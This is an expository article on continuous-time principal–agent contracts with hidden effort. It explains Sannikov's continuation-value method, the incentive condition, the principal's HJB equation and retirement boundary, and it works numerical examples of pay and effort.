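# Continuous-time contracts with hidden effort: Sannikov's recursive method and its extensions to several agents and state variables

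## The contracting problem and the mathematics it needs

A principal–agent problem arises when one party, the principal, pays another, the agent, for work the principal cannot observe. Economists call this difficulty hidden action, or moral hazard. Without a suitable contract, the agent may act against the principal's interest (Duetting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen 2024). The contract can depend only on what both parties observe, usually output, which depends partly on luck. In the continuous-time version, output arrives as an unbroken noisy stream, and pay can respond to it at every instant. Yuliy Sannikov's *A Continuous-Time Version of the Principal–Agent Problem* (2008), the standard treatment of this version, reduced the search over all possible contracts to solving one differential equation.

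An owner hires a manager to run a small firm. The firm's annual cash flow averages zero if the manager idles and 0.5 million if he works at intensity 0.5. In both cases, luck gives it a standard deviation of 1 million. The firm loses money in about 31% of years when the manager works, and it earns more than 0.5 million in about 31% of years when he idles, so an owner who sees only the bank account cannot reliably tell whether he worked.

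The owner could pay the manager a flat salary, but that would fully insure him against poor cash flow and leave him no financial reason to work. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2016), explaining that year's economics prize to the public, drew the parallel with car insurance, where drivers with full cover may grow careless, so insurers leave part of the loss with them. Tying pay to cash flow gives the manager a reason to work but also exposes him to luck, and if he is risk-averse, the owner has to pay him more to accept that risk. Suppose his utility from pay c is √c. A sure payment of 1 gives him utility 1. A coin toss between 0 and 4 gives him the same utility on average, but costs the owner 2 on average.

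Georgiadis (2022) notes in *Contracting with Moral Hazard* that if the owner is risk-neutral and the manager is risk-averse, constant pay would be best if she could write effort itself into the contract. Since she can't, she needs an incentive-compatible contract, meaning one under which the effort she recommends is also the manager's best choice. Oddly, as Georgiadis points out, the owner then knows exactly how hard the manager worked but still docks his pay after a bad year, because a contract without that threat would have given him no reason to work.

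### The model

In Sannikov's model, total output X up to time t follows

$$dX_t = a_t\,dt + \sigma\,dB_t .$$

Here a is the manager's effort, σ the size of the noise and B a Brownian motion, the standard model of continuous noise. Both parties see X; only the manager sees a. He gets utility u(c) from pay c and bears a cost h(a), and both parties discount the future at the same rate r. Their payoffs are

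$$\text{manager: } E\Big[r\int_0^\infty e^{-rt}\big(u(c_t)-h(a_t)\big)dt\Big],\qquad \text{owner: } E\Big[r\int_0^\infty e^{-rt}\,(a_t-c_t)\,dt\Big].$$

The factor r puts lifetime totals on the same scale as yearly flows, so a manager who gets a net utility of 2 a year forever has a payoff of 2. The owner chooses a pay rule and a recommended effort to maximise her payoff, subject to incentive compatibility and to giving the manager at least the utility he requires to sign.

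The owner is risk-neutral. The function u is increasing and concave, with u(0) = 0 and marginal utility falling to zero as pay grows, while h is increasing and convex with h(0) = 0. Pay cannot be negative (limited liability), and since u(0) = 0, the manager can always secure a payoff of at least zero by idling. He can neither save nor borrow, so he consumes his pay as he receives it.

The owner commits at time zero to the whole contract, including the parts she will later regret, and in the benchmark the manager cannot leave either. The manager's commitment is easy to relax, at least in discrete time. *Discrete-time dynamic principal–agent models* (Renner and Schmedders, 2020) lets him leave at any date by requiring that the contract always be worth at least as much to him as his outside option.

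### Noise, drift and the calculus for them

Brownian motion is the limit of coin tossing. Suppose a year is divided into 100 intervals, and in each one a fair coin toss moves B up or down by 0.1. Each move has variance 0.01, so the change over the year has variance 1. As the intervals shrink, with moves of size √Δt for an interval of length Δt, the path becomes continuous but stays jagged. In the limit, its change over any period of length t is normal with mean 0 and variance t, whatever happened before.

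Drift is the average rate of change, here a, and volatility is the scale of the noise, here σ. Over time, total drift grows faster than the standard deviation of the noise. With a = 0.5 and σ = 1, one working day (1/250 of a year) adds 0.002 of drift and noise with a standard deviation of 0.063, about thirty times as large. Over 25 years, the drift adds 12.5 and the noise has a standard deviation of only 5. We can therefore infer a good deal about effort from the cash produced over a career, but almost nothing from one day's cash.

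A martingale is a process whose expected future value equals its present value. B is a martingale, and so is any running forecast of a fixed quantity. For example, the expected number of heads in two coin tosses is 1 before the first toss and either 1.5 or 0.5 after it, which average 1. Such a forecast has no predictable drift, because the forecaster should already have adjusted it for any change they could predict.

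Itô's lemma gives the change in a function of a noisy variable. Let W stand at 1 and move to 1.1 or 0.9 with equal chance. On average W does not change, but W² becomes 1.21 or 0.81, which averages 1.01. The extra 0.01 comes from curvature. Ordinary calculus drops squared steps as negligible, but a Brownian step has size √Δt, so its square is Δt, as large as the drift. For dW = μ dt + s dB, the rule is

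$$df(W)=\Big(\mu f'(W)+\tfrac12 s^2 f''(W)\Big)dt+s f'(W)\,dB .$$

When f is concave, f'' is negative and noise lowers the average.

Dynamic programming splits a long decision into a choice now and the value of what follows. Suppose an owner can sell a machine for 10, or keep it for a year, earn 3, and then have a machine worth 12 or 4 with equal odds. At 10% interest, keeping it is worth 3 + 8/1.1, or about 10.3, so she keeps it. She needs to know only what the machine will be worth in each case, not its history. A quantity that sums up the past in this way is called a state variable. As the period shrinks to an instant, Itô's lemma gives the expected change in value, and the comparison becomes a differential equation called the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman (HJB) equation.

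### Why the direct attack fails

The contracting problem has no obvious state variable. Suppose the firm reports only "good" or "bad" each month for a year. A contract that may use the whole record contains 2 + 4 + … + 4,096 = 8,190 payments. The manager chooses whether to work or idle in each of 4,095 situations, so he has 2 to the power 4,095 possible plans, and the owner has to know which plan is best for him under every contract she considers. In continuous time the record is a curve, and pay is a function of the whole curve.

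Mathematicians call this a bilevel optimisation because one party's optimisation is a constraint in the other's. *Principal-agent problems with adverse selection* (2026) uses this term. *A continuous-time dynamic contracting problem with limited liability and finite horizon* (2026) describes the same structure as a Stackelberg game, in which the principal moves first and the agent picks a best response.

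Could the owner just ignore most of the record? Under special preferences, yes. Holmström and Milgrom showed in 1987 that with exponential utility and a monetary cost of effort the best contract is linear in total output. In general she can't, and a two-period argument by William Rogerson, which Georgiadis, in *Dynamic Principal-Agent Problems*, sets out in course notes, explains why. Move a little utility from the manager's first payment to all of his second-period payments. His incentives and his total stay the same, so at an optimum the owner's cost must not change either. One more unit of utility costs her 1/u′(c) in pay, and therefore

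$$\frac{1}{u'(c_1)} = E\Big[\frac{1}{u'(c_2)}\,\Big|\,x_1\Big],$$

where x₁ is first-period output. If second-period pay ignored x₁, the right-hand side would be the same after a good and a bad first period. First-period pay would then be the same too, and the manager would have no reason to work in that period. The best contract has to remember.

### Replacing one future by another

The contract need not depend on the full history. Spear and Srivastava (1987), in *On Repeated Moral Hazard with Discounting*, used the manager's continuation value W, his expected discounted utility from now on, as the state variable. A manager deciding how hard to work today cares how good his future will be after a good result and after a bad one, but not which payments make it that good. So the owner can replace the contract that follows some history with any other that gives the same W, without changing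 the manager's earlier incentives. She should therefore always use the most profitable continuation that delivers W, and the same continuation can follow any two histories that lead to the same W.

A two-period example shows the mechanism. In each period, the firm earns 20 (success) or 0 (failure). Work raises the chance of success from 1/4 to 3/4 and lowers the manager's utility by 1 unit. His utility from pay c is √c, nobody discounts, and the owner must give him 2.5 units of utility in all. Because work raises the chance of success by 1/2, he works only if success gives him at least 2 more units of utility than failure.

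The solution starts with the second period, when the owner owes him a promised utility W. The cheapest way to keep that promise and still induce effort is to give him utility W + 1.5 from pay after success and W − 0.5 after failure. This costs the owner (W + 1)² + 0.75 on average. The first term is what she would pay if she could see his effort, and the 0.75 is the extra pay that compensates him for bearing risk.

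In the first period the gap of 2 can come from pay, from the promise, or from both. Packing it all into one payment is expensive, since each further unit of utility costs more money than the last. The owner therefore splits it evenly:

| First result | Pay now | Promise W | Later pay after success | Later pay after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 6.25 | 1.5 | 9 | 1 |
| Failure | 2.25 | 0.5 | 4 | 0 |

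If the agent succeeds in the first period, he gets utility of 2.5 now and 1.5 later, for a total of 4. If he fails, he gets 1.5 now and 0.5 later, for a total of 2. The difference is exactly 2, so he works.

If the owner instead pays about 10.56 or 0.06 after a first success, rather than 9 or 1, the worker's utility from pay is 3.25 or 0.25. His continuation value is still 1.5, he still works in the second period, and his first-period calculation does not change. But expected second-period pay rises from 7 to about 7.94, so the owner has no reason to choose this contract.

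The whole contract costs her 11.25 on average. She would pay 10.125 if she could see effort, and 11.625 under the best contract in which second-period pay does not depend on the first result. Hidden action therefore adds 1.5 to her cost under that contract, and linking second-period pay to the first result saves 0.375, a quarter of the added cost.

The example also shows the role of commitment and the ban on saving. After a first success, the owner must keep a promise of 1.5, which costs her 7, though a promise of 0.5 would get the same work for 3. If she were free to cut the promise, the manager would foresee that, and his first-period incentive would shrink. He would also save some money after a first success if he could, because an extra unit is worth 0.2 units of utility to him now and 0.25 on average next period. Secret saving would also undermine the replacement argument. A footnote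 in Sannikov's 2007 manuscript of the same paper explains that the manager's past incentives would then depend on how his continuation value varies with his savings, as well as on its level.

With infinitely many periods there is no last one to start from, but the same step repeats. Write F(W) for the most the owner can earn while delivering W, x for the period's output, β for the discount factor and W₊(x) for the promise she carries forward. Then

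$$F(W)=\max_{a,\,c,\,W_+} E\big[x-c(x)+\beta F(W_+(x))\,\big|\,a\big]$$

subject to two constraints. The promise must be true, W = E[u(c(x)) − h(a) + βW₊(x) | a], and the effort a must maximise that same expectation. One number has replaced the record.

Spear and Srivastava's account of this recursion had gaps. Renner and Schmedders proved that the recursion has exactly one solution, which yields the optimum of the original problem, assuming little more than continuous functions and bounded choice sets. They also rejected the earlier claim that F always falls as W rises. The owner must deliver exactly W, so she cannot offer more when that would earn her more, as Spear and Srivastava had argued she could, and a very low W is too small to give the manager incentives. In the last period of the example, she earns 5 if she promises 0, because the manager idles and she pays nothing, and 12 if she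 promises 0.5.

Whether F is concave is less settled. Renner and Schmedders found the 1987 proof insufficient and suspect that the claim is false in general, though they had no counterexample that meets all of the original assumptions. F is not concave in the two-period example either, but that example's all-or-nothing effort violates those assumptions. Concavity matters later because, in continuous time, the loss from exposing the manager to noise depends on F″.

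Every round of the discrete recursion still contains a one-period contracting problem, with a payment and a new promise for each possible output. Phelan and Townsend solved such problems numerically in 1991 by repeated linear programming. Sannikov's move to continuous time leaves less to specify, because over an instant the promise changes only through its drift and its response to the noise. *Backward SDE characterization of the finite horizon Principal-Agent problem* (2026) stresses that this reduction yields a new control problem, with W as an additional state, which must still be solved.

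## How the agent's continuation value carries incentives

In continuous time, the manager's incentives come entirely from how his promise W responds to output. Pay is a flow, which adds up to nothing over an instant, so it can't reward that instant's output. In the two-period example, by contrast, he received half of his reward for an early success as pay and half as a larger promise.

Sannikov (2008) derives the motion of W for any pay rule c and recommended effort a, including bad ones. Choi (2014), in *On Sannikov's Continuous-Time Principal-Agent Problem*, points out that the pay rule also fixes what the manager gets if he ignores the recommendation, since the owner pays by output either way. His continuation value at time t is

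$$W_t=E^a\Big[r\int_t^\infty e^{-r(s-t)}\big(u(c_s)-h(a_s)\big)ds\,\Big|\,X_s,\ s\le t\Big].$$

The superscript a means that we take the average assuming the agent follows the recommendation from t onwards. W depends on past output, because that output affects his future pay and recommendations, but not on how hard he actually worked before t. The owner can therefore calculate W without seeing his effort, and the incentive proof depends on this.

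### The law of motion

Add to W what the manager has already received, all discounted to time zero:

$$V_t=r\int_0^t e^{-rs}\big(u(c_s)-h(a_s)\big)ds+e^{-rt}W_t .$$

V is the forecast at time t of the agent's payoff from the whole contract. If he complies, V is a martingale, because it is always a forecast of the same payoff, updated as information arrives.

The coin tosses that shift B up or down by 0.1 show how such a forecast can move. If the forecast is 2 and would rise to 2.03 after heads, it must fall to 1.97 after tails, because the two values have to average 2. Its change is therefore 0.3 times the change in B. The same reasoning applies after every sequence of tosses, though the multiple can depend on the sequence. The martingale representation theorem extends this to Brownian motion. If the only news is Brownian noise, every martingale moves by some multiple of that noise.

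Here the news is the difference between output and what the owner expected, dX − a dt. If the manager complies, this equals σ dBᵃ for a Brownian motion Bᵃ. So there is a process Y with

$$dV_t=re^{-rt}Y_t\,(dX_t-a_t\,dt).$$

The factor re⁻ʳᵗ is only a convenient scaling. The theorem gives no formula for Y, and it holds only if output is the only source of information. If the owner also randomized pay, W would change with the random draw too, and Sannikov excludes such contracts.

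Differentiating the definition of V directly gives

$$dV_t=re^{-rt}\big(u(c_t)-h(a_t)\big)dt-re^{-rt}W_t\,dt+e^{-rt}dW_t .$$

Equate the two expressions and multiply by eʳᵗ:

$$dW_t=r\big(W_t-u(c_t)+h(a_t)\big)dt+rY_t\,(dX_t-a_t\,dt).$$

Sannikov treats the manager's continuation value, W, as a debt. It grows at the interest rate r, falls as the owner pays the manager, and moves with each surprise in output. Take r = 0.1, σ = 1, u(c) = √c and h(a) = 0.5a² + 0.4a, the values in his numerical example. Suppose the owner owes W = 0.4, pays c = 0.09 and asks for effort 0.2. Interest adds 0.04 a year to the debt. The pay is worth 0.3 in utility, which reduces the debt by 0.03. The effort lowers the manager's utility by 0.1, which adds 0.01 because the owner has to make up for it later. On average, the debt rises by 0.02 a year. If Y = 0.6, each unit of unexpected output adds 0.06, so over a year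 the surprises move W with a standard deviation of about 0.06, three times the drift.

The drift of the continuation value looks different when we measure it in money. In *A continuous-time dynamic contracting problem with limited liability and finite horizon*, the manager receives a single payment at the end, has exponential utility and bears an effort cost of a²/2. The state variable is the sure sum he would accept in place of the rest of the contract. Even without interest, this sum must rise on average by Y²/2 per unit of time for his effort and by ρσ²Y²/2 for the risk he bears, where ρ is his risk aversion. Sannikov's equation has no separate risk term because W is already in units of utility.

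### Effort changes the odds

So far we have assumed that the manager complies. If he deviates, his pay is still the same function of output and the same output paths are still possible, but their probabilities change.

Possamaï and Touzi (2020), in *Is there a Golden Parachute in Sannikov's principal–agent problem?*, set up the model in this way. They start from probabilities under which output is pure noise, X = σB⁰ (taking X to start at zero). Effort a then multiplies the probability of each path up to time t by the weight

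$$\exp\Big(\frac1{\sigma^2}\int_0^t a_s\,dX_s-\frac1{2\sigma^2}\int_0^t a_s^2\,ds\Big).$$

By Girsanov's theorem, output has drift a under the new probabilities, and the rest is again σ times a Brownian motion. Switching to the new probabilities is called a change of measure.

For the small firm, with σ = 1 million and effort 0.5, the weight after one year is exp(0.5X − 0.125). If the manager works rather than idles, a year that brings in 1 million is about 1.45 times as likely, and a year that loses 1 million is about 0.54 times as likely. Any record of finite length could occur whether he works or idles, so the owner can never prove from the accounts that he idled.

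The weights must average to one to define probabilities, and bounded effort is enough to ensure this. *Backward SDE characterization of the finite horizon Principal-Agent problem* derives this condition from Novikov's criterion, while the limited-liability paper puts no bound on effort and assumes the condition directly.

Now let the owner recommend a while the manager chooses some other effort â. Output really follows dX = â dt + σ dB^â, where B^â is a Brownian motion under the probabilities that â creates. Hence

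$$dX_t-a_t\,dt=(\hat a_t-a_t)\,dt+\sigma\,dB^{\hat a}_t .$$

The owner believes the left-hand side is a surprise with mean zero, but the manager knows that it has a drift and that this drift will carry over to his continuation value.

### The incentive condition and its proof

Sannikov's incentive condition is that the recommended effort is optimal for the manager exactly when, at almost every moment and after almost every history,

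$$Y_t a_t-h(a_t)\ \ge\ Y_t a'-h(a')\quad\text{for every feasible effort } a'.$$

Ya is what effort adds to the agent's continuation value, and h(a) is the utility he loses by exerting it. "Almost every" allows exceptions that take up no time in total or have probability zero, because they cannot affect his payoff.

To prove it, take any other effort plan â and suppose the manager follows it until time t and complies afterwards. His expected payoff, given what has happened up to t, is

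$$\hat V_t=r\int_0^t e^{-rs}\big(u(c_s)-h(\hat a_s)\big)ds+e^{-rt}W_t .$$

The owner calculates the W in this formula from past output, not past effort, so it is still correct for a manager who has been deviating.

Compare this with V. The pay is the same, the effort cost is h(â) instead of h(a), and the surprise in output now has drift â − a. Putting these together gives

$$d\hat V_t=re^{-rt}\Big(\big[Y_t\hat a_t-h(\hat a_t)\big]-\big[Y_ta_t-h(a_t)\big]\Big)dt+re^{-rt}Y_t\sigma\,dB^{\hat a}_t .$$

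Suppose the condition fails over some stretch of time with positive probability. Let â be the effort that maximises Ya′ − h(a′) at every moment. Under â, the drift of V̂ is never negative and is sometimes positive, so the expected value of V̂ exceeds W₀ at some time t. The manager therefore does better by choosing â until t and the recommended effort afterwards, so the recommended effort was not optimal.

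Suppose instead that the condition holds. Then the drift of V̂ is never positive, whichever plan the agent picks, so V̂ is a supermartingale, a process that cannot rise on average. Its expected value at t is therefore at most W₀, so the agent cannot gain from any deviation that ends at a fixed date.

The proof needs one more step to cover deviations that never end. As t grows, the first part of V̂ approaches the manager's payoff from deviating forever, and the second part is e⁻ʳᵗW. W is bounded below because pay never gives negative utility and the cost of effort has a maximum, since the set of feasible efforts is compact. So e⁻ʳᵗW cannot stay below zero in the limit, and deviating forever is also worth at most W₀. Without this bound, the manager could deviate forever and let his promised value keep falling without ever bearing the loss.

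The limited-liability paper presents the same proof under the name "martingale optimality principle". The method is to find a payoff process that starts from the same value under every effort plan, and is a supermartingale under all of them and a martingale under one. The plan that makes it a martingale is the best reply.

In the numerical example, with Y = 0.6 and recommended effort 0.2, idling for a year saves the manager effort worth 0.01 of lifetime payoff. But output falls short of the owner's expectation by 0.2 on average, which lowers the manager's promised payoff by 0.012, so he loses 0.002 overall. (Discounting within the year barely changes these figures.) Raising his effort to 0.5 for the year also leaves him worse off, because his promised payoff rises by 0.018 on average while the extra work is equivalent to losing 0.0225.

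### The least sensitivity that induces an effort

How large must Y be to get effort a? Sannikov writes γ(a) for the smallest value that works:

$$\gamma(a)=\min\{\,y\ge 0:\ a \text{ maximises } ya'-h(a') \text{ over feasible } a'\,\}.$$

If the manager can choose any effort in an interval and h is smooth, he works until the marginal cost of effort equals Y, so γ(a) = h′(a) for a > 0. With h(a) = 0.5a² + 0.4a, this gives

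$$\gamma(a)=a+0.4 .$$

The agent chooses effort Y − 0.4 when the sensitivity Y is above 0.4 and no effort otherwise. Because the marginal cost of effort starts at 0.4, the owner cannot induce a little effort by imposing only a little risk. Effort of 0.01 requires a sensitivity of 0.41, whereas zero effort requires none (γ(0) = 0). If the cost were 0.5a² alone, as in the limited-liability paper's worked case, effort would equal sensitivity.

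Suppose the manager can only idle or work at 0.5. He works if 0.5Y is at least the whole cost h(0.5) = 0.325, so γ(0.5) = 0.325/0.5 = 0.65. In general, with two effort levels, 0 and a, γ(a) = h(a)/a. The gap of 2 in the two-period example was also the cost of work divided by its effect.

| Sensitivity Y | Effort if he may choose any level from 0 to 1 | Effort if he may choose only 0 or 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
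| 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Inducing effort of 0.5 takes a smaller Y in the last column because the manager there can choose only 0.5 or zero. At Y = 0.65, a manager who could choose any effort level would cut back to 0.25. A manager with only the two options is indifferent between them, and the usual convention is that he then does what the owner prefers.

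Possamaï and Touzi express the manager's reply through the convex conjugate of the cost,

$$h^*(Y)=\max_{a'}\{Ya'-h(a')\},$$

which is the most he can get out of a given sensitivity. Its slope is his effort. With a free choice in the example, h* is zero up to 0.4 and (Y − 0.4)²/2 after that, until he reaches the highest feasible effort. With two efforts it is zero up to 0.65 and 0.5Y − 0.325 beyond. The kink at 0.65 is the point of indifference, where both slopes, 0 and 0.5, are best replies.

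If the cost of effort is not convex, some efforts may have no γ(a). For example, suppose efforts of 0, 0.5 and 1 cost 0, 0.4 and 0.5. The manager prefers 0.5 to 0 only if Y is at least 0.8, and prefers it to 1 only if Y is at most 0.2, so no contract gets him to choose 0.5. Sannikov's assumption that h is convex rules this out, at least when effort can take any value in an interval. The proof of the incentive condition does not use convexity, because the condition compares the recommended effort with every alternative, not just nearby ones.

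To induce effort a, W must therefore have a volatility of at least rγ(a)σ. For effort 0.5, with a free choice of effort and r = 0.1, that is 0.09 a year. The owner chooses the minimum because she has to pay the manager for bearing risk. In the two-effort case, a Y of 0.9 exposes the manager to more risk than a Y of 0.65 without getting her any more work. Choi calls this an economic argument and notes that it relies on F being concave, which Sannikov establishes only later.

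### Why checking each instant is enough

A manager has far more elaborate options than a moment's idling. He could slack for five years and then work hard, or slack only after good results. It is a little surprising that a condition on single instants takes care of all of them. The reason is visible in the drift of V̂. Adding it up gives the manager's total gain from following â until t:

$$E^{\hat a}[\hat V_t]-W_0=E^{\hat a}\Big[r\int_0^t e^{-rs}\Big(\big[Y_s\hat a_s-h(\hat a_s)\big]-\big[Y_sa_s-h(a_s)\big]\Big)ds\Big].$$

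The manager's gain from a long deviation is exactly the sum of the gains at each instant, none of which is positive. If Y stays at 0.6 and recommended effort at 0.2 for five years, idling throughout leaves the manager about 0.008 worse off. Having idled for four of those years does not make idling in the fifth any more attractive.

The agent can't gain by slacking now to reach a history where incentives are weaker and he can work less. Slacking lowers output, which changes both W and Y, but the fall in W already accounts for the value of everything that follows, including any lighter work. Economists call this kind of result the one-shot deviation principle in discrete-time games, and Choi uses the term for Sannikov's condition too.

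The method works because past effort leaves no trace except in output, which the owner sees. Effort today changes only today's output and today's cost. *Backward SDE characterization of the finite horizon Principal-Agent problem* relaxes this restriction in a model with a single final payment, letting the productivity and cost of effort depend on the entire past path of output. The best replies are still the efforts that maximise the same kind of expression at almost every moment. The owner also sees that path, so she still calculates the manager's continuation value, W, correctly.

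If the manager's skill grew with unobserved practice, a few years of idling would leave him less productive than the owner believed, and his true prospects would no longer match her W. Secret savings cause the same mismatch. Williams (2008), in *On Dynamic Principal-Agent Problems in Continuous Time*, finds that when states are hidden from the principal, contracts must track more than the agent's utility. The condition also assumes that σ is fixed, and it needs another term if the manager can change the volatility of output.

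### From the law of motion back to a contract

The owner can also use the equation to construct a contract. She picks a starting debt W₀. At each moment, she chooses a payment c and an effort a, sets Y = γ(a), and updates W as output comes in. The incentive condition holds by construction, so she no longer has to search through the manager's possible plans.

The W that the principal records is not always what the contract is worth to the manager. Suppose she starts at W₀ = 0.4, pays nothing, asks for no effort and sets Y = 0. The equation for W holds, with W growing at rate r forever, but the manager never receives anything, so his true continuation value is zero. To rule out postponing payment forever, the expected value of e⁻ʳᵗW must shrink to zero as t grows. A contract that keeps W between two fixed bounds, as Sannikov's optimal one does, meets this condition.

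Choi identified a subtler gap. Once W is the state variable, the mathematics allows pay and effort to depend on the noise Bᵃ, but the owner sees only output. To recover the noise, she has to subtract the recommended effort from output, and that effort may itself depend on the noise. If pay, effort and sensitivity are functions of W alone and do not change too abruptly with it, she can solve for all of them from output. Choi found that Sannikov had not proved this for his optimal contract. The problem does not arise in the limited-liability model because the proof constructs the optimal contract directly from observed output.

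The same model limits the owner's choice of Y. The final payment cannot be negative, so W can never be negative. If W reaches zero, the final payment must be zero whatever happens next, and Y is zero from then on. The manager then has no reason to work because he has nothing to gain or lose, so the owner has to consider how close W is to zero each time she raises Y.

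## The principal's differential equation and the contract it yields

Once the owner sets Y = γ(a), she only has to choose the manager's pay and the effort to ask for at each moment. Both depend on W alone. Sannikov finds them by solving a single differential equation for the owner's best profit, F(W).

### Deriving the equation

Suppose the owner pays c and asks for effort a over a short interval dt, and then continues optimally. She earns r(a − c)dt on average during the interval. At the end she holds a contract worth F(W + dW), which she discounts at rate r. Since W has drift r(W − u(c) + h(a)) and volatility rγ(a)σ, Itô's lemma gives the average change in F as

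$$r\big(W-u(c)+h(a)\big)F'(W)\,dt+\tfrac12r^2\sigma^2\gamma(a)^2F''(W)\,dt .$$

If she has chosen well, her profit and this change together exactly make up for the discounting, rF(W)dt. Dividing by r dt gives the HJB equation:

$$F(W)=\max_{a>0,\;c\ge0}\Big\{a-c+F'(W)\big(W-u(c)+h(a)\big)+\tfrac12r\sigma^2\gamma(a)^2F''(W)\Big\}.$$

The first term, a − c, is current profit. The second is the owner's gain or loss from the drift in what she owes the manager. The last is her loss from exposing him to noise, which arises because F is concave. Effort is positive here because the equation covers only the time he is employed.

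For computation, Sannikov solves for the second derivative:

$$F''(W)=\min_{a>0,\;c\ge0}\frac{F(W)-a+c-F'(W)\big(W-u(c)+h(a)\big)}{\tfrac12r\sigma^2\gamma(a)^2}.$$

The maximum has become a minimum because F is at least as large as the expression in braces for every choice of a and c. F″ is therefore no larger than the ratio for any choice, and it equals the ratio for the best one. Given F and F′ at one value of W, the formula gives F″, which a computer can use to approximate F and F′ at the next value of W.

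Pay and effort enter the HJB equation separately, so the owner can choose them one at a time. In Sannikov's example (u = √c, h = 0.5a² + 0.4a, r = 0.1, σ = 1), if F′ = −1 and F″ = −2 at the current W, promising the manager one more unit of utility costs the owner 1 in future profit. Giving him that unit now through pay costs 1/u′(c) = 2√c. She raises his pay until the two costs are equal, at c = 0.25.

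For effort, she maximises

$$a+F'(W)h(a)+\tfrac12r\sigma^2\gamma(a)^2F''(W).$$

One more unit of effort brings the principal 1. It costs her a + 0.4 to compensate the manager for the work and another 0.2(a + 0.4) to compensate him for the extra risk. The gain equals the total cost at a = 0.433, so she asks for that much effort. Without the cost of risk, she would ask for 0.6.

### Where employment ends

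A second-order equation has many solutions, and the right one depends on what happens when employment ends. The owner can retire the manager at any time by paying him a constant c forever and asking for no effort. He gets u(c) and she gets −c, so her retirement profit is

$$F_0(u(c))=-c ,$$

which is −W² in the example.

The lower boundary condition is F(0) = 0. Because the manager can always idle, the owner can give him a continuation value of exactly zero only by never paying him again, and then he won't work.

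At the top, the owner chooses the retirement point, which Sannikov writes as W_gp, for "golden parachute". Two conditions hold there:

$$F(W_{gp})=F_0(W_{gp}),\qquad F'(W_{gp})=F_0'(W_{gp}).$$

The first condition, value matching, means that her profit doesn't jump when he retires. The second, smooth pasting, means that F and F₀ have the same slope where they meet. If F fell more steeply than F₀ there, the two curves would form a kink that bends upwards. Over a short time Δt, noise around the kink would raise her average profit by an amount proportional to √Δt, while the loss from waiting would be proportional only to Δt, so she should wait. If F fell less steeply, it would lie below F₀ just before the meeting point, and she should have retired him earlier.

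The owner gives up the manager's effort at a high W because of the income effect. A well-paid manager values extra money less, so compensating him for work costs more. In the example, a manager who retires with W receives c = W², so extra utility costs the owner 2W per unit. Even the first bit of effort lowers the manager's utility by 0.4 per unit of output. Compensating him for it costs 0.8W, which is more than the output is worth once W exceeds 1.25. The owner must also compensate him for risk, so she gives up his effort at a W below 1.25.

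Strulovici and Szydlowski (2015), in *On the smoothness of value functions and the existence of optimal strategies*, distinguish smooth pasting from a stronger property, super contact. Smooth pasting concerns the choice of when to stop and requires only a continuous first derivative. The HJB equation also requires a second derivative, to account for the noise. They prove that value functions have this second derivative in a broad class of problems with one state variable, if the noise never vanishes. The noise in W can't vanish during employment here, because any positive effort requires a sensitivity of at least 0.4.

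### Shooting for the right slope

We know F(0) but not F′(0) or W_gp. In the shooting method, we guess F′(0), solve the equation forwards from zero, and check whether the curve reaches F₀. Sannikov shows that a steeper start gives a curve that is higher and steeper everywhere. If the starting slope is too small, the curve crosses below F₀. If it is very large, F climbs above the greatest feasible effort and keeps rising, though no contract could earn the principal that much. The right slope is the largest one whose curve still reaches F₀. At that slope the curve touches F₀ without crossing it, so smooth pasting holds.

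In the example, we can carry out the minimisation by hand. It gives

$$F''=-10\Big(F'+\frac1Y\Big),\qquad Y=2\big[F+0.4-(W-0.08)F'-c\big],$$

with c = (F′/2)² where F′ is negative and c = 0 elsewhere. Effort is Y − 0.4.

The curve that starts with a slope of 2.45 crosses F₀ near W = 0.77, while the one that starts with a slope of 2.5 never comes within 0.05 of F₀. A starting slope of about 2.46 makes the curve just touch F₀, at W_gp ≈ 0.96, where the manager retires on pay of about 0.92 a year.

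This curve is still only a candidate for the owner's best profit. To prove that it is the best, Sannikov adds up what the owner has earned so far and what the curve predicts for the rest:

$$G_t=r\int_0^te^{-rs}(a_s-c_s)\,ds+e^{-rt}F(W_t).$$

When pay, effort and sensitivity attain the maximum in the HJB equation, the drift of G is zero, so the owner's expected profit is F(W₀). Under any other incentive-compatible contract, the drift is zero or negative because its choices do no better in the equation, so the owner earns at most F(W₀). The proof of the incentive condition used the same method, applied to the manager's payoff.

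Sannikov's first theorem combines these results to give the optimal contract. For a starting value between 0 and W_gp, the contract pays c(W), specifies effort a(W), and updates W with each surprise in output until W first reaches 0 or W_gp. Possamaï and Touzi found gaps in the proof that a suitable solution exists, and they also found cases with no upper retirement point. Their own computation of this example does have one. Strulovici and Szydlowski, who took the smooth solution as given, added a simple condition on the cost of effort under which the path of the noise determines the path of W.

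### More than the manager asks for

In the example, the owner's profit rises from zero to about 0.125 at W = 0.13, then falls, and turns negative at about W = 0.34. She should therefore promise the manager 0.13 even if he would accept zero. A lower promise saves money, but it leaves W so close to zero that a short run of bad luck would end his employment.

Possamaï and Touzi give an exact condition for this gift to be worthwhile when F₀ starts flat, as it does here. Some effort a must be worth more than the cost of the risk needed to induce it from a manager who has almost nothing. In the example, this means a > r(a + 0.4)² for some a, which holds if r is below 0.625. Above that, no contract earns the owner a profit.

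The result doesn't depend on pay flowing continuously. *Sequential optimal contracting in continuous time* (2024) computes a model with the same square-root utility in which the owner pays only at set dates. The owner's profit function is also concave and eventually falls, pay rises with W, and a manager with a low reservation utility again gets more than he requires. *A continuous-time dynamic contracting problem with limited liability and finite horizon* finds a similar signing premium that grows with the length of the contract. The authors take this as evidence that bargaining power alone doesn't explain such premiums, since it would give the same premium for any length.

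### Pay and effort over a career

Solving the example's equation numerically gives the following values. The first and last rows are limits, since the manager retires on reaching either end.

| W | Profit F | Cost of promised utility, −F′ | Risk term, −0.1F″ | Pay c | Effort a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2.46 | 3.30 | 0 | 0.79 |
| 0.08 | 0.11 | −0.59 | 1.56 | 0 | 0.63 |
| 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.84 | 0.003 | 0.66 |
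| 0.4 | −0.06 | 1.09 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| 0.6 | −0.32 | 1.42 | 0.15 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | −0.63 | 1.71 | 0.14 | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| 0.96 | −0.92 | 1.92 | 0.11 | 0.92 | 0.09 |

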